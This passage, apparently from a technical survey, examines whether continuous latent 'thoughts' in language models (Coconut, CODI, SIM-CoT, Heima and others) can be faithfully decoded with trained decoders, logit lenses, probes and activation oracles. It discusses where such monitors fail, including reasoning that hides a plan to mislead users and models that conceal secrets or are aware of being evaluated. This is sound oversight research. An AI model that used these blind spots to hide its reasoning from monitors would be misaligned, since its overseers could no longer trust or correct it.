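| Does it stand for a moment in time? | Yes, one step of the environment | No, one pass through the network |
| Does the sequence lead to the current output? | No, the policy acts without running a rollout | Yes, the answer can depend on every thought |
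| Several alternatives in one vector? | Mostly not, because a random draw picks one | Possible, because there is no draw |
| Does one vector carry everything forward? | Yes, the next state depends only on it and the action | No, the question and earlier thoughts remain available |

Continuous thoughts have the advantage in the fourth row. A correct translation of a continuous thought could explain the answer the model is about to give, whereas a decoded Dreamer rollout shows what the policy may have trained on. The translation might not explain the answer, though, because some models answer just as well when researchers remove their continuous thoughts.

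The difference in the third row makes captions difficult to write. A viewer knows that frame 20 of a Dreamer video shows the maze one step after frame 19. In the grass problem, two vectors together replace one subtraction, and nothing determines how the subtraction is split between them. Shen and colleagues noticed that meaningful readings in CODI often alternate with apparently meaningless ones, and suggested that the model may need the pass in between to finish each calculation.

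The difference in the last row limits what even a perfect decoder could show. Dreamer's world model has to store the red door in its latent state or lose it. A language model can retrieve the $100 price of a cut from the question whenever it needs it, so it doesn't have to copy the price into its thoughts. A translation of the thoughts alone might therefore omit part of the calculation.

All of these differences affect how to interpret a decoding, but the missing observation prevents the decoder from being trained at all. The difference in the second row is less of an obstacle, since MuDreamer and LePlanner showed that a post-hoc decoder can recover images from vectors learned without a decoder. However, each of those vectors was paired with an image that served as the decoder's training target.

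### What could serve as the target

One candidate is the written reasoning. The training data contain the steps that Coconut's thoughts replaced, and LOTUS trains its vectors to predict those steps. But a written step records one way of solving the problem, and the model may have used another. The steps also have to be matched to the vectors. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that solutions in MATH, a collection of competition problems, are continuous prose with no marked steps, so methods that pair each vector with one step can't be used on them.

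For visual problems, the decoder's target could be an image. If the problem is to work out what a shape looks like after a half turn, a program can draw the shape at successive angles, and researchers can train a decoder to rebuild each drawing from the corresponding thought. This is the closest match to Dreamer. It works only for problems that someone can draw, and the drawings show the stages researchers expect, which may not be the ones the model goes through.

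A third option is to use the model's own vocabulary. The last hidden state normally goes into the vocabulary head, so a researcher can apply the head to a continuous thought and see which words score highest. Hao et al. and Shen et al. both found intermediate results of calculations this way, although neither group's training loss requires the thoughts to be readable.

Another design, soft thinking, builds the connection to words into the thoughts. Each thought is an average of word embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities:

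s = Σ pᵢ eᵢ

The weights pᵢ then describe the vector exactly in words. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, nearly all the weight usually went to one word. Replacing the soft thought with that word alone hardly changed the vectors inside the model (average cosine similarity 0.996), so soft thoughts are readable largely because they are almost a written chain of thought.

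In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) use continuous thoughts that are not tied to words. Each thought is a mixture of learned vectors, which start as the embeddings of common words but can move anywhere during training. On five maths tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 57.3% of problems per attempt, compared with 61.4% for the best version that kept the vocabulary. With 32 attempts per problem, it did slightly better, at 86.2% against 85.2%. So far, giving up the readable version gains little accuracy, though each reasoning step takes less computation.

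The last candidate is the vector itself, which a second network would rebuild from a description in words. This target exists for every thought and needs no labels. But as the codebooks for arithmetic showed, the network can rebuild the vector perfectly even when the description is false.

### Thoughts without a short translation

A more basic objection is that some computation has no reasonably short equivalent in words. Someone who rotates several shapes in their head would struggle to write down what they are doing, and a network might rotate hundreds. Hao and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which the language areas stay largely inactive while people reason. Ordinary language models also compute a lot between one word and the next, and researchers can't yet put most of that into words either.

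Every vector can be translated into text in a trivial sense. A GPT-2 vector has 768 entries, which at 16 bits each come to 12,288 bits, and about 790 tokens could encode them. Nobody would learn anything from reading those tokens, so the objection is about how long an understandable translation would have to be.

For Zhu and colleagues' construction, we can estimate the length of a full translation. A thought that holds several branches can easily be written as a list, such as "Alex could be a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus or a grimpus." Each list has at most n entries and there are D thoughts, so the full translation needs at most n × D entries. Because D is smaller than n, this is below n², roughly the length of the best known written solution. The translation can be complete and understandable, but it may lose most of the brevity that the vectors provided.

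A picture may translate the rotating shapes better than a sentence would, and models that can produce images could supply one. Pictures would help with anything a person could take in at a glance, but not with thoughts that are neither verbal nor visual, and nobody knows how common those would be.

Another reply is that a monitor doesn't need the whole thought. To find out whether a model intends to deceive a user, it might need one sentence about the intention and nothing about the geometry. This makes the task much smaller, provided the translator can select the relevant sentence. But a short summary omits most of what is in the vector, and a reader can't tell from the summary whether the omitted part would have changed the conclusion.

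The written steps that guide Coconut's training, without which it failed on GSM8K, may also keep its thoughts close to reasoning that people would recognise. But its loss rewards thoughts only for being useful, and a method that learned without written examples would lack even this connection to human reasoning.

### Whether anyone uses them

Coconut, CODI and the methods that followed are research prototypes, and none of these papers describes a deployed frontier model. The trained models range from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a 14-billion-parameter chess model built on Qwen3 (Kshirsagar, 2026, *The Weight of Silence*). A deployed model could still use continuous thoughts, since companies don't always disclose how their models work.

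The looping reported in GPT-6 Astra happens before the model produces a token, whereas a continuous thought replaces the token as the next input. LOTUS combines the two by running a whole set of latent positions through the same model several times before it writes the answer.

Continuous thoughts are hard to train with reinforcement learning, which is one obstacle to their wider use. Developers rely on reinforcement learning to improve written reasoning, and the usual method makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable. A continuous thought contains no tokens, and Kshirsagar cites a study in which this method failed to improve a Coconut-style model. In his own chess model, reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61% but did not make the moves stronger. Koriagin and colleagues work around the lack of tokens by adding random noise to each thought, which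 gives the training method a probability to adjust.

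## Decoders trained on written reasoning steps

A decoder for continuous thoughts needs a training target, and the written solutions that come with many maths problems can serve as one. Developers can train a second network alongside the reasoning model to write out step 1 from the first thought, step 2 from the second, and so on. This is the closest copy of Dreamer's design in language models, except that the decoder produces a line of reasoning instead of an image.

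### One written step per thought

In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) added such a decoder to fix unstable training in Coconut. They had raised the number of latent steps in GPT-2 from one to five, with two thoughts per step, to give it more room to reason. Accuracy generally improved up to four steps, but with five, training sometimes collapsed, and the worst model solved 12.5% of the problems. When they applied the vocabulary head to the thoughts of failed models, they found mostly numbers and hardly any operators such as + and −. The thoughts had also become nearly identical, with an average distance of 4.2 between them, compared with 28.3 in a successful five-step run.

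Wei and colleagues blame Coconut's loss, which doesn't specify what any particular thought should contain. Their decoder has the same architecture as the language model. It receives the thought zₖ and learns to write step sₖ of the solution, one token at a time:

L_step = −Σₖ log p(sₖ | zₖ)

The full loss is a weighted sum of L_step and the usual loss on the answer. (The equations treat each pair of thoughts as a single vector.) The gradient of L_step passes through the decoder into zₖ and on into the language model, as Dreamer's reconstruction gradient passes into its encoder. After training, developers can discard the decoder so it doesn't slow the model down, or keep it to read the thoughts.

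One test problem starts with 120 watermelons, of which 30% go first and three quarters of the rest go later. From four successive latent steps, the decoder wrote:

- 0.3 × 120 = 36
- 120 − 36 = 84
- ¾ × 84 = 63
- 84 − 63 = 21

The decoder never receives the question, so it could only have got the 120 from the thought. The model keeps producing thoughts after it reaches the answer, and these decode to the answer again. Wei and colleagues leave the repeats out of their illustrations.

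### What the decoder's gradient changes

The accuracies below are for GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. The last column shows the same model after training on written reasoning.

| Model and method | No decoder | With SIM-CoT's decoder | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 1B, Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
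| Llama 1B, CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3B, CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 8B, CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

The decoder helps Coconut a lot. The gains over CODI are less certain, because Wei and colleagues trained the comparison models themselves and got lower scores than the CODI paper reports. Compared with the published scores of 43.7% for GPT-2 and 55.6% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, adding the decoder makes GPT-2 slightly worse and Llama half a point better. Written reasoning also scores much higher on the two largest models.

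Coconut without the decoder is roughly comparable to the DreamerV2 agent whose image gradient Hafner and colleagues blocked. That agent could hardly play, but Coconut loses only about eight or nine points, because the answer and the staged training on written steps still shape its thoughts.

The decoder's gradient changes the thoughts as well as the accuracy. With five latent steps, the average distance between thoughts rose to 32.8, compared with 28.3 in a successful run without the decoder. Accuracy may have improved because the thoughts now contain the written steps and the model uses them, or only because the loss keeps the thoughts different from one another. To find out which, researchers could train the decoder to write something distinct but useless from each thought, such as successive phrases of the question. If accuracy rose just as much, the content of the steps would not be the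 reason.

For the 1-billion-parameter Llama with CODI, a decoder of the same size raised accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but larger decoders lowered it, to 50.4% with 3 billion parameters and 50.0% with 8 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that a larger network's vectors match the smaller model's poorly. The drop below 52.7% does not fit another possibility, that a strong decoder might ignore the thought, as Alemi and colleagues' decoder ignored its vector when drawing digits, because accuracy would then stay near 52.7%.

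### Predicting the next part of a solution

*CoLT* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses a decoder on questions about images. Its model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, produces three continuous thoughts and then the answer. The researchers cut each written solution into three spans and train a decoder with 0.6 billion parameters to write the next span from the current thought. For a 150-token solution, the decoder has to write about 50 tokens from a single vector, whereas SIM-CoT's decoder writes one short equation.

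The gradient of this forward loss flows into the thoughts, as in SIM-CoT. Hu and colleagues add two more losses. For the backward loss, the decoder reads a span of the solution, and the loss compares the direction of the decoder's last hidden vector with that of the matching thought. For the internal loss, a small extra network predicts each thought from the previous one, without any text. The model doesn't need any of these networks after training.

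The next table gives average accuracy on four sets of image questions. The averages for the two rows without thoughts come from the paper's scores for each set.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct answer, no reasoning | 63.9% |
| Three thoughts, no extra loss | 63.6% |
| Internal loss only | 65.8% |
| Forward loss only | 68.0% |
| Backward loss only | 69.3% |
| Forward and backward | 71.9% |
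| Written reasoning | 72.6% |
| All three losses | 74.8% |

Without an extra loss, using the thoughts was no better than answering straight away. The internal loss added 2.2 points although it uses no written reasoning, so such losses probably help partly by giving the thoughts some structure. The forward loss added 4.4 points, so the written content may matter too.

The result for the backward loss is hard to reconcile with its printed formula. The formula treats the thought as fixed, so the loss can change only the decoder, which the model doesn't use when it answers. The loss alone therefore shouldn't improve accuracy, yet the reported gain is 5.7 points. The code may differ from the formula, and until someone settles this, the ablation is weaker evidence than it appears.

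CoLT's lead over written reasoning may also be partly due to extra training. Hu and colleagues trained CoLT on a further set of image problems and don't report results for a version that wrote out its reasoning after the same training.

Another of their experiments gives evidence on whether the answer depends on the thoughts. They took the model trained with three thoughts and ran it with only one, and accuracy fell by 5.2 to 5.5 points on each of three tests. An unfamiliar number of thoughts might lower accuracy by itself, but running the same model with eight thoughts lowered it by only 1.2 points. The second and third thoughts therefore seem to contribute to the answer. The experiment doesn't show that this contribution comes from the part of them that the decoder puts into words.

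Hu and colleagues print decoded thoughts for two problems. One describes a pattern of circles row by row, noting which slices are green, and then identifies the missing circle. The other gives the sum of blocks that stand for hundreds, tens and ones. Both read well, but neither their paper nor SIM-CoT reports how often decoded text matches the reference solution.

### A decoder that also receives the question

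Shen, Wang and colleagues do measure the match in *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking* (2025). Their system, Heima, starts from a model that answers questions about images after writing a summary of its approach, a caption of the image and a passage of reasoning. They replace each of these three parts with one special token, as *Expediting and Elevating Large Language Model Reasoning via Hidden Chain-of-Thought Decoding* (2024) had done for a whole chain of thought. On one test this cut the average output from 181 tokens to 13. Average accuracy across six tests fell from 61.1% to 58.0%.

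The special token for the caption is the same for every image, but the last hidden vector at that position varies with the image, and Heima's decoders read this vector. Each of the three parts has its own decoder, built on a Llama with 8 billion parameters. The decoder receives the vector, the question and an instruction to explain the thinking, but not the image, and learns to write the original summary, caption or reasoning. Shen, Wang and colleagues freeze the reasoning model during this training, so the decoders don't affect its vectors. The decoders are therefore post-hoc, although their training data are much like SIM-CoT's.

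The vector also differs somewhat from a continuous thought, because Heima generates its special tokens in the ordinary way and the next input is the token's fixed embedding rather than the vector. In a standard transformer, later positions can use the results of lower layers at this position, but not the final vector. The decoder therefore translates a vector that the reasoning model uses only to choose its next token. The lower layers may contain much of the same information, but that needs a separate check.

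| | SIM-CoT | CoLT | Heima |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters the decoder | One latent step | One thought | The vector, the question and an instruction |
| What it learns to write | The matching step | The next span of the solution | The matching part of the reasoning |
| Does its gradient shape the vectors? | Yes | Yes, through the forward loss | No |
| Does the model need it to answer? | No | No | No |
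| Reported match with the reference | Selected examples | Two examples | Scores on 4,300 examples |

Shen, Wang and colleagues compared Heima's decoded text with the originals in several ways, including BLEU-4, which measures the overlap in runs of up to four words on a scale from 0 to 100. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate the similarity from 1 (different themes with little overlap) to 5 (well aligned).

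| Part | BLEU-4 | GPT-4o's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Caption | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning | 11.2 | 3.2 |

BLEU-4 penalises correct paraphrases, so the low values in that column alone aren't alarming. The order of the ratings is more informative. The summary was rated highest, and Shen, Wang and colleagues explain that it relies mainly on the question. The decoder receives the question, so it did best where it needed the vector least. The caption was rated lowest, and it depends on an image that the decoder never receives.

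In another example, the caption decoder does seem to have recovered some information about the image. Asked which brand of car a picture showed, the model answered that it was a black BMW. The decoder described "a sleek, modern sports car with a black exterior" and a distinctive logo. The question mentioned a car but not its colour. Still, many cars are black, and a decoder trained on thousands of captions could guess "sleek" and "modern" from the word "car". This one example therefore doesn't show whether the description came from information in the vector or from a good guess.

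In the abstract of a 2026 revision, Shen, Wang and colleagues conclude from the reconstructions that the information gap between the written reasoning and the special tokens is minimal. To support this, they would need to compare the scores with those of a decoder given only the question.

### Decoding without the vector

The lower bound on mutual information changes when the decoder also receives the question x:

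I(s; z | x) ≥ H(s | x) + E[log q(s | x, z)]

H(s | x) is the uncertainty about the step that remains after reading the question. If half of all written solutions to the watermelon problem begin with 0.3 × 120 = 36, the number taken, and half with 0.7 × 120 = 84, the number left, this uncertainty is one bit. A decoder that has read the question can write a correct first step with every number in place, so its output gives at most one bit of evidence about the thought. If every solution began the same way, even a perfect decoding would give no evidence about the thought.

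Researchers can measure how much the vector adds by training a second decoder with a blank in its place and comparing the two losses. The comparison is fair only if both decoders are trained equally, because an undertrained second decoder would make the vector look more informative than it is. Researchers can also run a test that takes less compute, in which they keep the question but swap in a vector from another problem. If the decoder still writes the step that fits the question, it is not using the vector.

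SIM-CoT, CoLT and the main text of Heima's first version report no test with a blank or swapped vector. The test matters most for Heima, because its decoder also receives the question and could draw on it instead of the vector. The decoders in SIM-CoT and CoLT don't receive the question, so when they write the right numbers for a particular problem, those numbers must have come from the vector.

Even then, some of a decoded step can come from the decoder, because each token it writes helps it to predict the next. The loss on the first watermelon step splits into two parts:

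−log p("0.3 × 120 =" | z) − log p("36" | "0.3 × 120 =", z)

Any decoder that can multiply will make the second part almost zero, whether or not the thought contains 36. The decoded line shows that the thought contains the two numbers and the operation, but not that the model has multiplied the numbers. Training the decoder to write the result first, as in "36 = 0.3 × 120", wouldn't show this either, because the decoder could multiply the numbers in its own layers before writing anything.

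### An explanation in place of an observation

Dreamer's decoder learns from images that the environment produced, regardless of what the agent's network was computing. SIM-CoT trains its decoder on solutions that earlier researchers generated with GPT-4. The training set is an enlarged version of GSM8K with 385,000 problems, and the solution steps are bare equations.

The watermelon problem has a shorter solution than the four steps above. If 30% go and then three quarters of the rest, the number left is 120 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 21. A model could solve it this way without ever computing 36 or 63, but the training would still reward a decoder for writing both. This resembles the ARC report's worst case, a reporter that repeats what a person would conclude. Because the gradient also reaches the thoughts, the model would learn to store 36 where the decoder can find it, even if it didn't use the number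 in its own calculation.

The vector has plenty of room for this. Specifying an equation with two numbers below 1,024 and one of four operators takes 10 + 10 + 2 = 22 bits, and the result needs no more because the numbers and operator determine it. A GPT-2 thought can hold 12,288 bits, so even a decoder with a perfect score on every step would leave almost all of the vector unexplained.

SIM-CoT's decoder also couldn't express most of what a safety monitor would look for, because it has learned to write equations. If a thought contained both a sum and a plan to mislead the user, the decoder would probably write only the sum. A decoder that learned from prose, like CoLT's, has a wider vocabulary, but it too learns to write the kinds of reasoning found in its reference solutions. For it to decode deceptive reasoning, those solutions would have to include examples of such reasoning, correctly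 matched to the thoughts behind them.

*SemCoT* (2025) uses a sentence transformer, a network that compares texts by meaning, to score how well the reasoning vectors agree with the written reasoning. No decoder has to reproduce each word, so the method tolerates different wording, but it still depends on the written solution as its standard.

Problems that the model gets wrong would be a useful test of the decoder. With SIM-CoT's decoder, GPT-2 still fails on 55% of GSM8K, but the printed examples all end in the right answer. If the decoded steps for a failed problem contain a mistake that leads to the model's wrong answer, the decoder is probably following the model's own calculation. If the steps are all correct but the answer is wrong, the thoughts contain a good solution that the model didn't use. Wei and colleagues propose using the decoder to diagnose errors, which will work reliably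 only if the decoded steps usually contain the mistake that led to the wrong answer.

### Images as targets

For visual problems, the target can be an image instead of a sentence. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier method, LVR, that trains a model's latent vectors to approximate the features a vision encoder extracts from an additional image. They object that every training problem needs such an image supplied. CoLT, which doesn't need them, averaged 79.1% over eight tests, while LVR scored 73.6%. The two systems are built on different models, so the gap isn't evidence that words make better targets than images.

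How closely this resembles Dreamer depends on the image. Suppose the question is which month had the highest sales, and the extra image is a close-up of one bar in a sales chart. The close-up is part of a real observation, so nobody has to decide how the model ought to reason about it. If a decoder can redraw the bar from the vector, the vector contains information about that bar. The redrawn bar would not show whether the model had compared it with the others or what it had concluded.

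The extra image might instead be a maze with half of the route drawn in. That drawing is a step in somebody's solution, but the model may have found a different route. A decoder that also receives the empty maze can also score well by copying it. In a 64 by 64 pixel image, a 20-pixel route segment covers less than 0.5% of the area, so a copy of the empty maze gets more than 99.5% of the pixels right. The error of the empty maze is therefore the baseline to beat, just as the average image was for Bansal and colleagues' decoders.

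### The case for training thoughts to be decodable

These objections are strongest against a decoder fitted afterwards, which has to describe a calculation the model has already learned. When the decoder is part of training, the calculation can still change. Suppose the first thought has to contain 36 so that the decoder can output it. Subtracting 36 from 120 may then be the easiest way for the model to get 84, in which case the model comes to use the written solution. On this view, the reference steps guide the model's reasoning during training, and the decoder describes that reasoning correctly because the two developed together.

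Dreamer is a precedent, since its policy acts on latent states that the image loss shaped. SIM-CoT's results fit the same pattern. Its decoder improved Coconut's accuracy on problems from datasets it had not trained on. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 83.5% to 90.8% for GPT-2 and from 63.3% to 87.7% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama. Storing steps only so the decoder could read them would not obviously help the model with new problems.

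But the better accuracy could still come from keeping the thoughts distinct from one another. Even if the model uses the steps at the end of this training, it may later stop. If a developer discards the decoder and trains the model further with rewards only for right answers, the model is no longer trained to keep the steps in its thoughts. The old decoder could still produce tidy equations from the vectors after the model had started using them differently. Keeping L_step in the later training would reduce that risk, but it requires a written solution for every problem, and nobody has one for the hardest problems.

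## Reading continuous thoughts with tools fitted after training

SIM-CoT's decoder changes the thoughts it describes, so researchers need other tools to read an already trained model without altering it. They have mostly studied continuous thoughts with two simple tools, the logit lens and the linear probe. Activation oracles are language models that can answer questions about a vector in sentences, but they can also make up the answers.

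### The logit lens

The logit lens, which Hao and colleagues applied to Coconut's thoughts, turns a vector into a ranked list of tokens. It rescales a hidden vector h in the way the model's last step does (a normalisation, written LN), multiplies it by the model's own vocabulary head W and lists the tokens with the highest scores:

scores = W · LN(h)

The method gets its name from a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist. Researchers often apply it to the vectors between layers to see how a prediction develops.

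*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) shows what the lens produces for a GPT-2 Coconut model. In one GSM8K problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The list for the first vector includes 3 and 10, and the next list has 30 at the top. Later lists include 5 and 8, then have 40 at the top, and finally have 70, the correct answer, at the top. One list in between contains a full stop, "whereas" and "plus".

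The lens has no trained parts and can't multiply 3 by 10, so the 30 must come from the vector. But it returns a list of tokens for any vector, even random noise, and a person then decides which tokens mean something. That person will notice the 30 and may ignore "whereas". The lens also misses anything that no single token expresses. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had to count a 5 as a match for 0.5, because the model splits 0.5 into several tokens.

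### Linear probes

A linear probe answers one question about a vector, such as whether the model is multiplying. A researcher collects vectors z, labels each of them yes or no, and fits the weights w and the constant b in

p = σ(w · z + b)

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a GPT-2 vector, the probe has 769 adjustable numbers.

A probe can find a false connection between vectors and labels. With 769 training vectors or fewer, it can almost always fit any set of labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new vectors counts. Even a probe that is accurate on new vectors may have learned something that merely accompanies the label. If most multiplication problems contain the word "each", a probe could detect "each" and appear to detect multiplication.

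*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses a linear map with many outputs to recover the hidden vectors of written reasoning steps from averaged blocks of continuous thoughts. It concludes from the close match that the thoughts are "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process". The match shows that the steps can be decoded from the thoughts, but not that the decoding is faithful.

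### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's vectors. Pan and colleagues introduced the task in 2024 under the name LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained more general versions. Each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it reads. Its prompt consists of a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds one of the vectors v to the oracle's own hidden vector h at each placeholder:

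h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle then writes its answer in ordinary text. Dividing by ‖v‖ gives every vector the same length before scaling, so the oracle can't distinguish vectors that differ only in length.

The training data contain about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions hidden from the user, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In a large share, the task is to predict up to 20 tokens that come before or after the ones the vectors were taken from. This task needs no labels, because any text already contains the answers.

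Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles can find what a model conceals, using 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, models had learned the favourite foods and sports of invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, so the oracle could not answer through text inversion, which means recovering the words of the prompt from the vectors. Oracles for openly available models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%.

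Oracles can invent far more than the other tools can. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrongly and usually answer even when their confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Oracles can also miss information that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. The order of the options in a question can also affect the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and presents the options in both orders to offset the oracle's bias towards one position.

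| | Logit lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | One vector | One vector | One or more vectors and a question |
| What comes out | A ranked list of tokens | One probability | Free text |
| What it learns from | Nothing | Labelled vectors | Text, and questions with answers |
| Main risk | A person picks the tokens that fit | It detects something that accompanies the label | It writes a plausible answer that isn't in the vector |

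Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that work in text. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a newer recipe, in which 5% of the training is predicting the next step of a written chain of thought. This is closer to reading a model's reasoning, but a model with continuous thoughts doesn't write that step out. The nearest text is the question before the thoughts and the answer after them, and an oracle could learn to recover both without describing the reasoning in between.

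### Two intermediate results in fixed places

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a CODI model built on the 1-billion-parameter Llama. They wrote 20 templates for three-step problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10 to make 1,000 prompts. In one prompt, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

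The logit lens showed the 8 at the third of the model's six thoughts and the 16 at the fifth. The pattern held across the prompts, including those the model answered incorrectly. Most of the other thoughts gave no clear reading. The 24 did not appear, which makes sense because CODI's training leaves out the last written step.

To find out whether the model uses these values, Cywinski and colleagues overwrote thoughts while the model was running. Accuracy stayed the same when they replaced the third or fifth thought with an average from other prompts with the same intermediate value, but dropped when the average came from prompts with a different value. Neither replacement affected accuracy at the other positions.

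A drop in accuracy might only mean that the replacement had confused the model, so Cywinski and colleagues also checked whether the answer changed to the number the new vector predicts. If a vector for 20 replaces the one for 16 in the team problem, the answer should change from 24 to 8 + 20 = 28. The models gave the predicted number much more often than with a random vector, though not in most cases. Cywinski and colleagues point out that the prompt still contained the original numbers, so the model could partly work out the answer from those.

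They therefore blurred the numbers in the prompt. For each template, they averaged the model's internal vectors for the question over 50 versions with different numbers, which preserved the structure of the problem. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting the original thoughts back raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for an intact prompt. Thoughts averaged over other prompts with the same two intermediate values did just as well, so those two numbers seem to be nearly everything the thoughts contributed. This is strong evidence that the reading of 8 and 16 is faithful, but the reading is incomplete, since more than half of the model's accuracy depends on information that the thoughts don't supply.

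The study was a short research sprint, and the researchers name several limits. Every template had exactly two intermediate results, so the researchers knew in advance what to look for. This may also explain why the values always appeared in the same places. The model was small and had learned to write out its reasoning while learning to use continuous thoughts.

### How often the thoughts matter

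Cywinski and colleagues also measured how much the thoughts improve accuracy, using one model trained to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after six thoughts. The original CODI paper had compared its model with one that had never seen written reasoning, so part of the gain could have come from the training data. On GSM8K, the new model scored 36.7% directly, 42.1% after written reasoning and 41.6% after six thoughts. Thoughts helped more on MultiArith, where they raised accuracy from 67.8% to 83.3%, but made almost no difference on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions (67.2% directly and 66.9% with thoughts).

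Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined this for both Coconut and CODI. They trained GPT-2 versions of each for a workshop paper and added the 1-billion-parameter Llama in a fuller paper. Every model used six thoughts. In one test, they cut the thoughts short by inserting the end marker early, and recorded how many thoughts a model needed before its answer first matched the one it gave after all six.

On the logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models needed almost none of their thoughts. The average share needed was 0.3% or less, except for CODI on GPT-2 with ProsQA, where it was 2.5%. If an answer changes without thoughts, the share for that problem is at least a sixth, so these averages limit how many answers can have changed. Coconut must have given the same answer without thoughts at least 99% of the time. CODI must have done so about 98% of the time, or at least 85% on GPT-2 with ProsQA.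 Models that used written reasoning needed between 46% and 92% of their steps on the same puzzles.

The models could still have used thoughts when thoughts were available. To check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each thought with the average thought at that position, which removes any information specific to the problem.

| Model | Share of thoughts needed on GSM8K | Change in GSM8K accuracy with average thoughts | Change on the logic puzzles |
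|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 54% | −26.0 points | 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 44% | −31.5 points | +0.2 |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | 20% | −5.8 points | 0.0 |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 31% | −25.0 points | −0.1 to 0.0 |

The thoughts therefore matter on GSM8K and hardly at all on the logic puzzles.

Even on GSM8K, a model can rely on the thoughts without needing them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer in all three ways. GPT-2 with Coconut scored 22.4% when answering directly and 22.1% with thoughts. For CODI on Llama, thoughts lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, whereas Cywinski and colleagues had found a gain of 4.9 points with much the same method. A model that has learned to answer directly can apparently do most of what the thoughts do without them.

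### Searching for the written solution

Because the logic puzzles don't depend on the thoughts, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for readable reasoning only in GSM8K. They automated the search rather than picking out meaningful tokens by eye. The program takes the ten highest-scoring tokens at each thought and works backwards through a known solution. For Carmen's puzzles, it starts at 70, looks for 30 and 40 at earlier positions, then looks for the numbers that produce them. It counts the solution as found only if every number appears before the result that depends on it. Each problem has up to ten accepted solutions.

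CODI rarely stores numbers that already appear in the question, so the result depends heavily on whether the program may take them from the question.

| GPT-2 model | Found in the thoughts alone | Found with numbers from the question | The same, for wrong answers | Best of five solutions to other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 65% | 93% | 36% | 7% |
| CODI | 8% | 71% | 24% | 2% |

The table covers problems the model answered correctly, except in the third column of figures. On Llama, the program found a solution for at least 65% of correct answers when it could use the question's numbers.

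The higher figures come from an easier test. For a two-step problem with all its starting numbers in the question, the program only has to find one intermediate result among the top ten tokens of some earlier thought. The comparison with other problems only partly controls for this, because their solutions usually contain different numbers and lead to a different answer. A stricter comparison would use incorrect combinations of the problem's own numbers.

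The rate also falls as problems get longer. It drops from 99% at two steps to 38% at five for Coconut, and from 85% to 20% for CODI, although the five-step figures are based on only 13 problems for Coconut and 20 for CODI.

Some of the failures are due to the search. In a problem about crabs, the written solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. Coconut's thoughts contained 36 and 46 but no 76, and the model apparently added all three numbers at once, which none of the accepted solutions did. The search also failed on the watermelon problem, though the logit lens showed 36, 84 and 63 in the right order before the answer, 21. The written solution writes 30% as 30/100, but the thoughts contained no 100.

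The SIM-CoT model may have stored 36 and 63 only because its decoder was trained to output them. The Coconut model in the second case had no such decoder, and its thoughts still contained both numbers. However, it was trained on written solutions, so it may have learned the steps from them.

The thoughts behind a wrong answer can be readable too. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at first. The lens shows 40 and then 140, the model's answer. The model had added the allowance to the total instead of subtracting it. A reader could have found the mistake from the thoughts alone, but this is one example, and solutions were generally much harder to find when the answer was wrong.

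### Reading a step without knowing the solution

A monitor can't rely on a known solution, because it has to read reasoning that nobody has written down in advance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a method that starts from the thoughts. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each thought and lists the sums that could have produced it. It then changes a number in the question and checks whether the reading changes as it should if the proposed sum is right.

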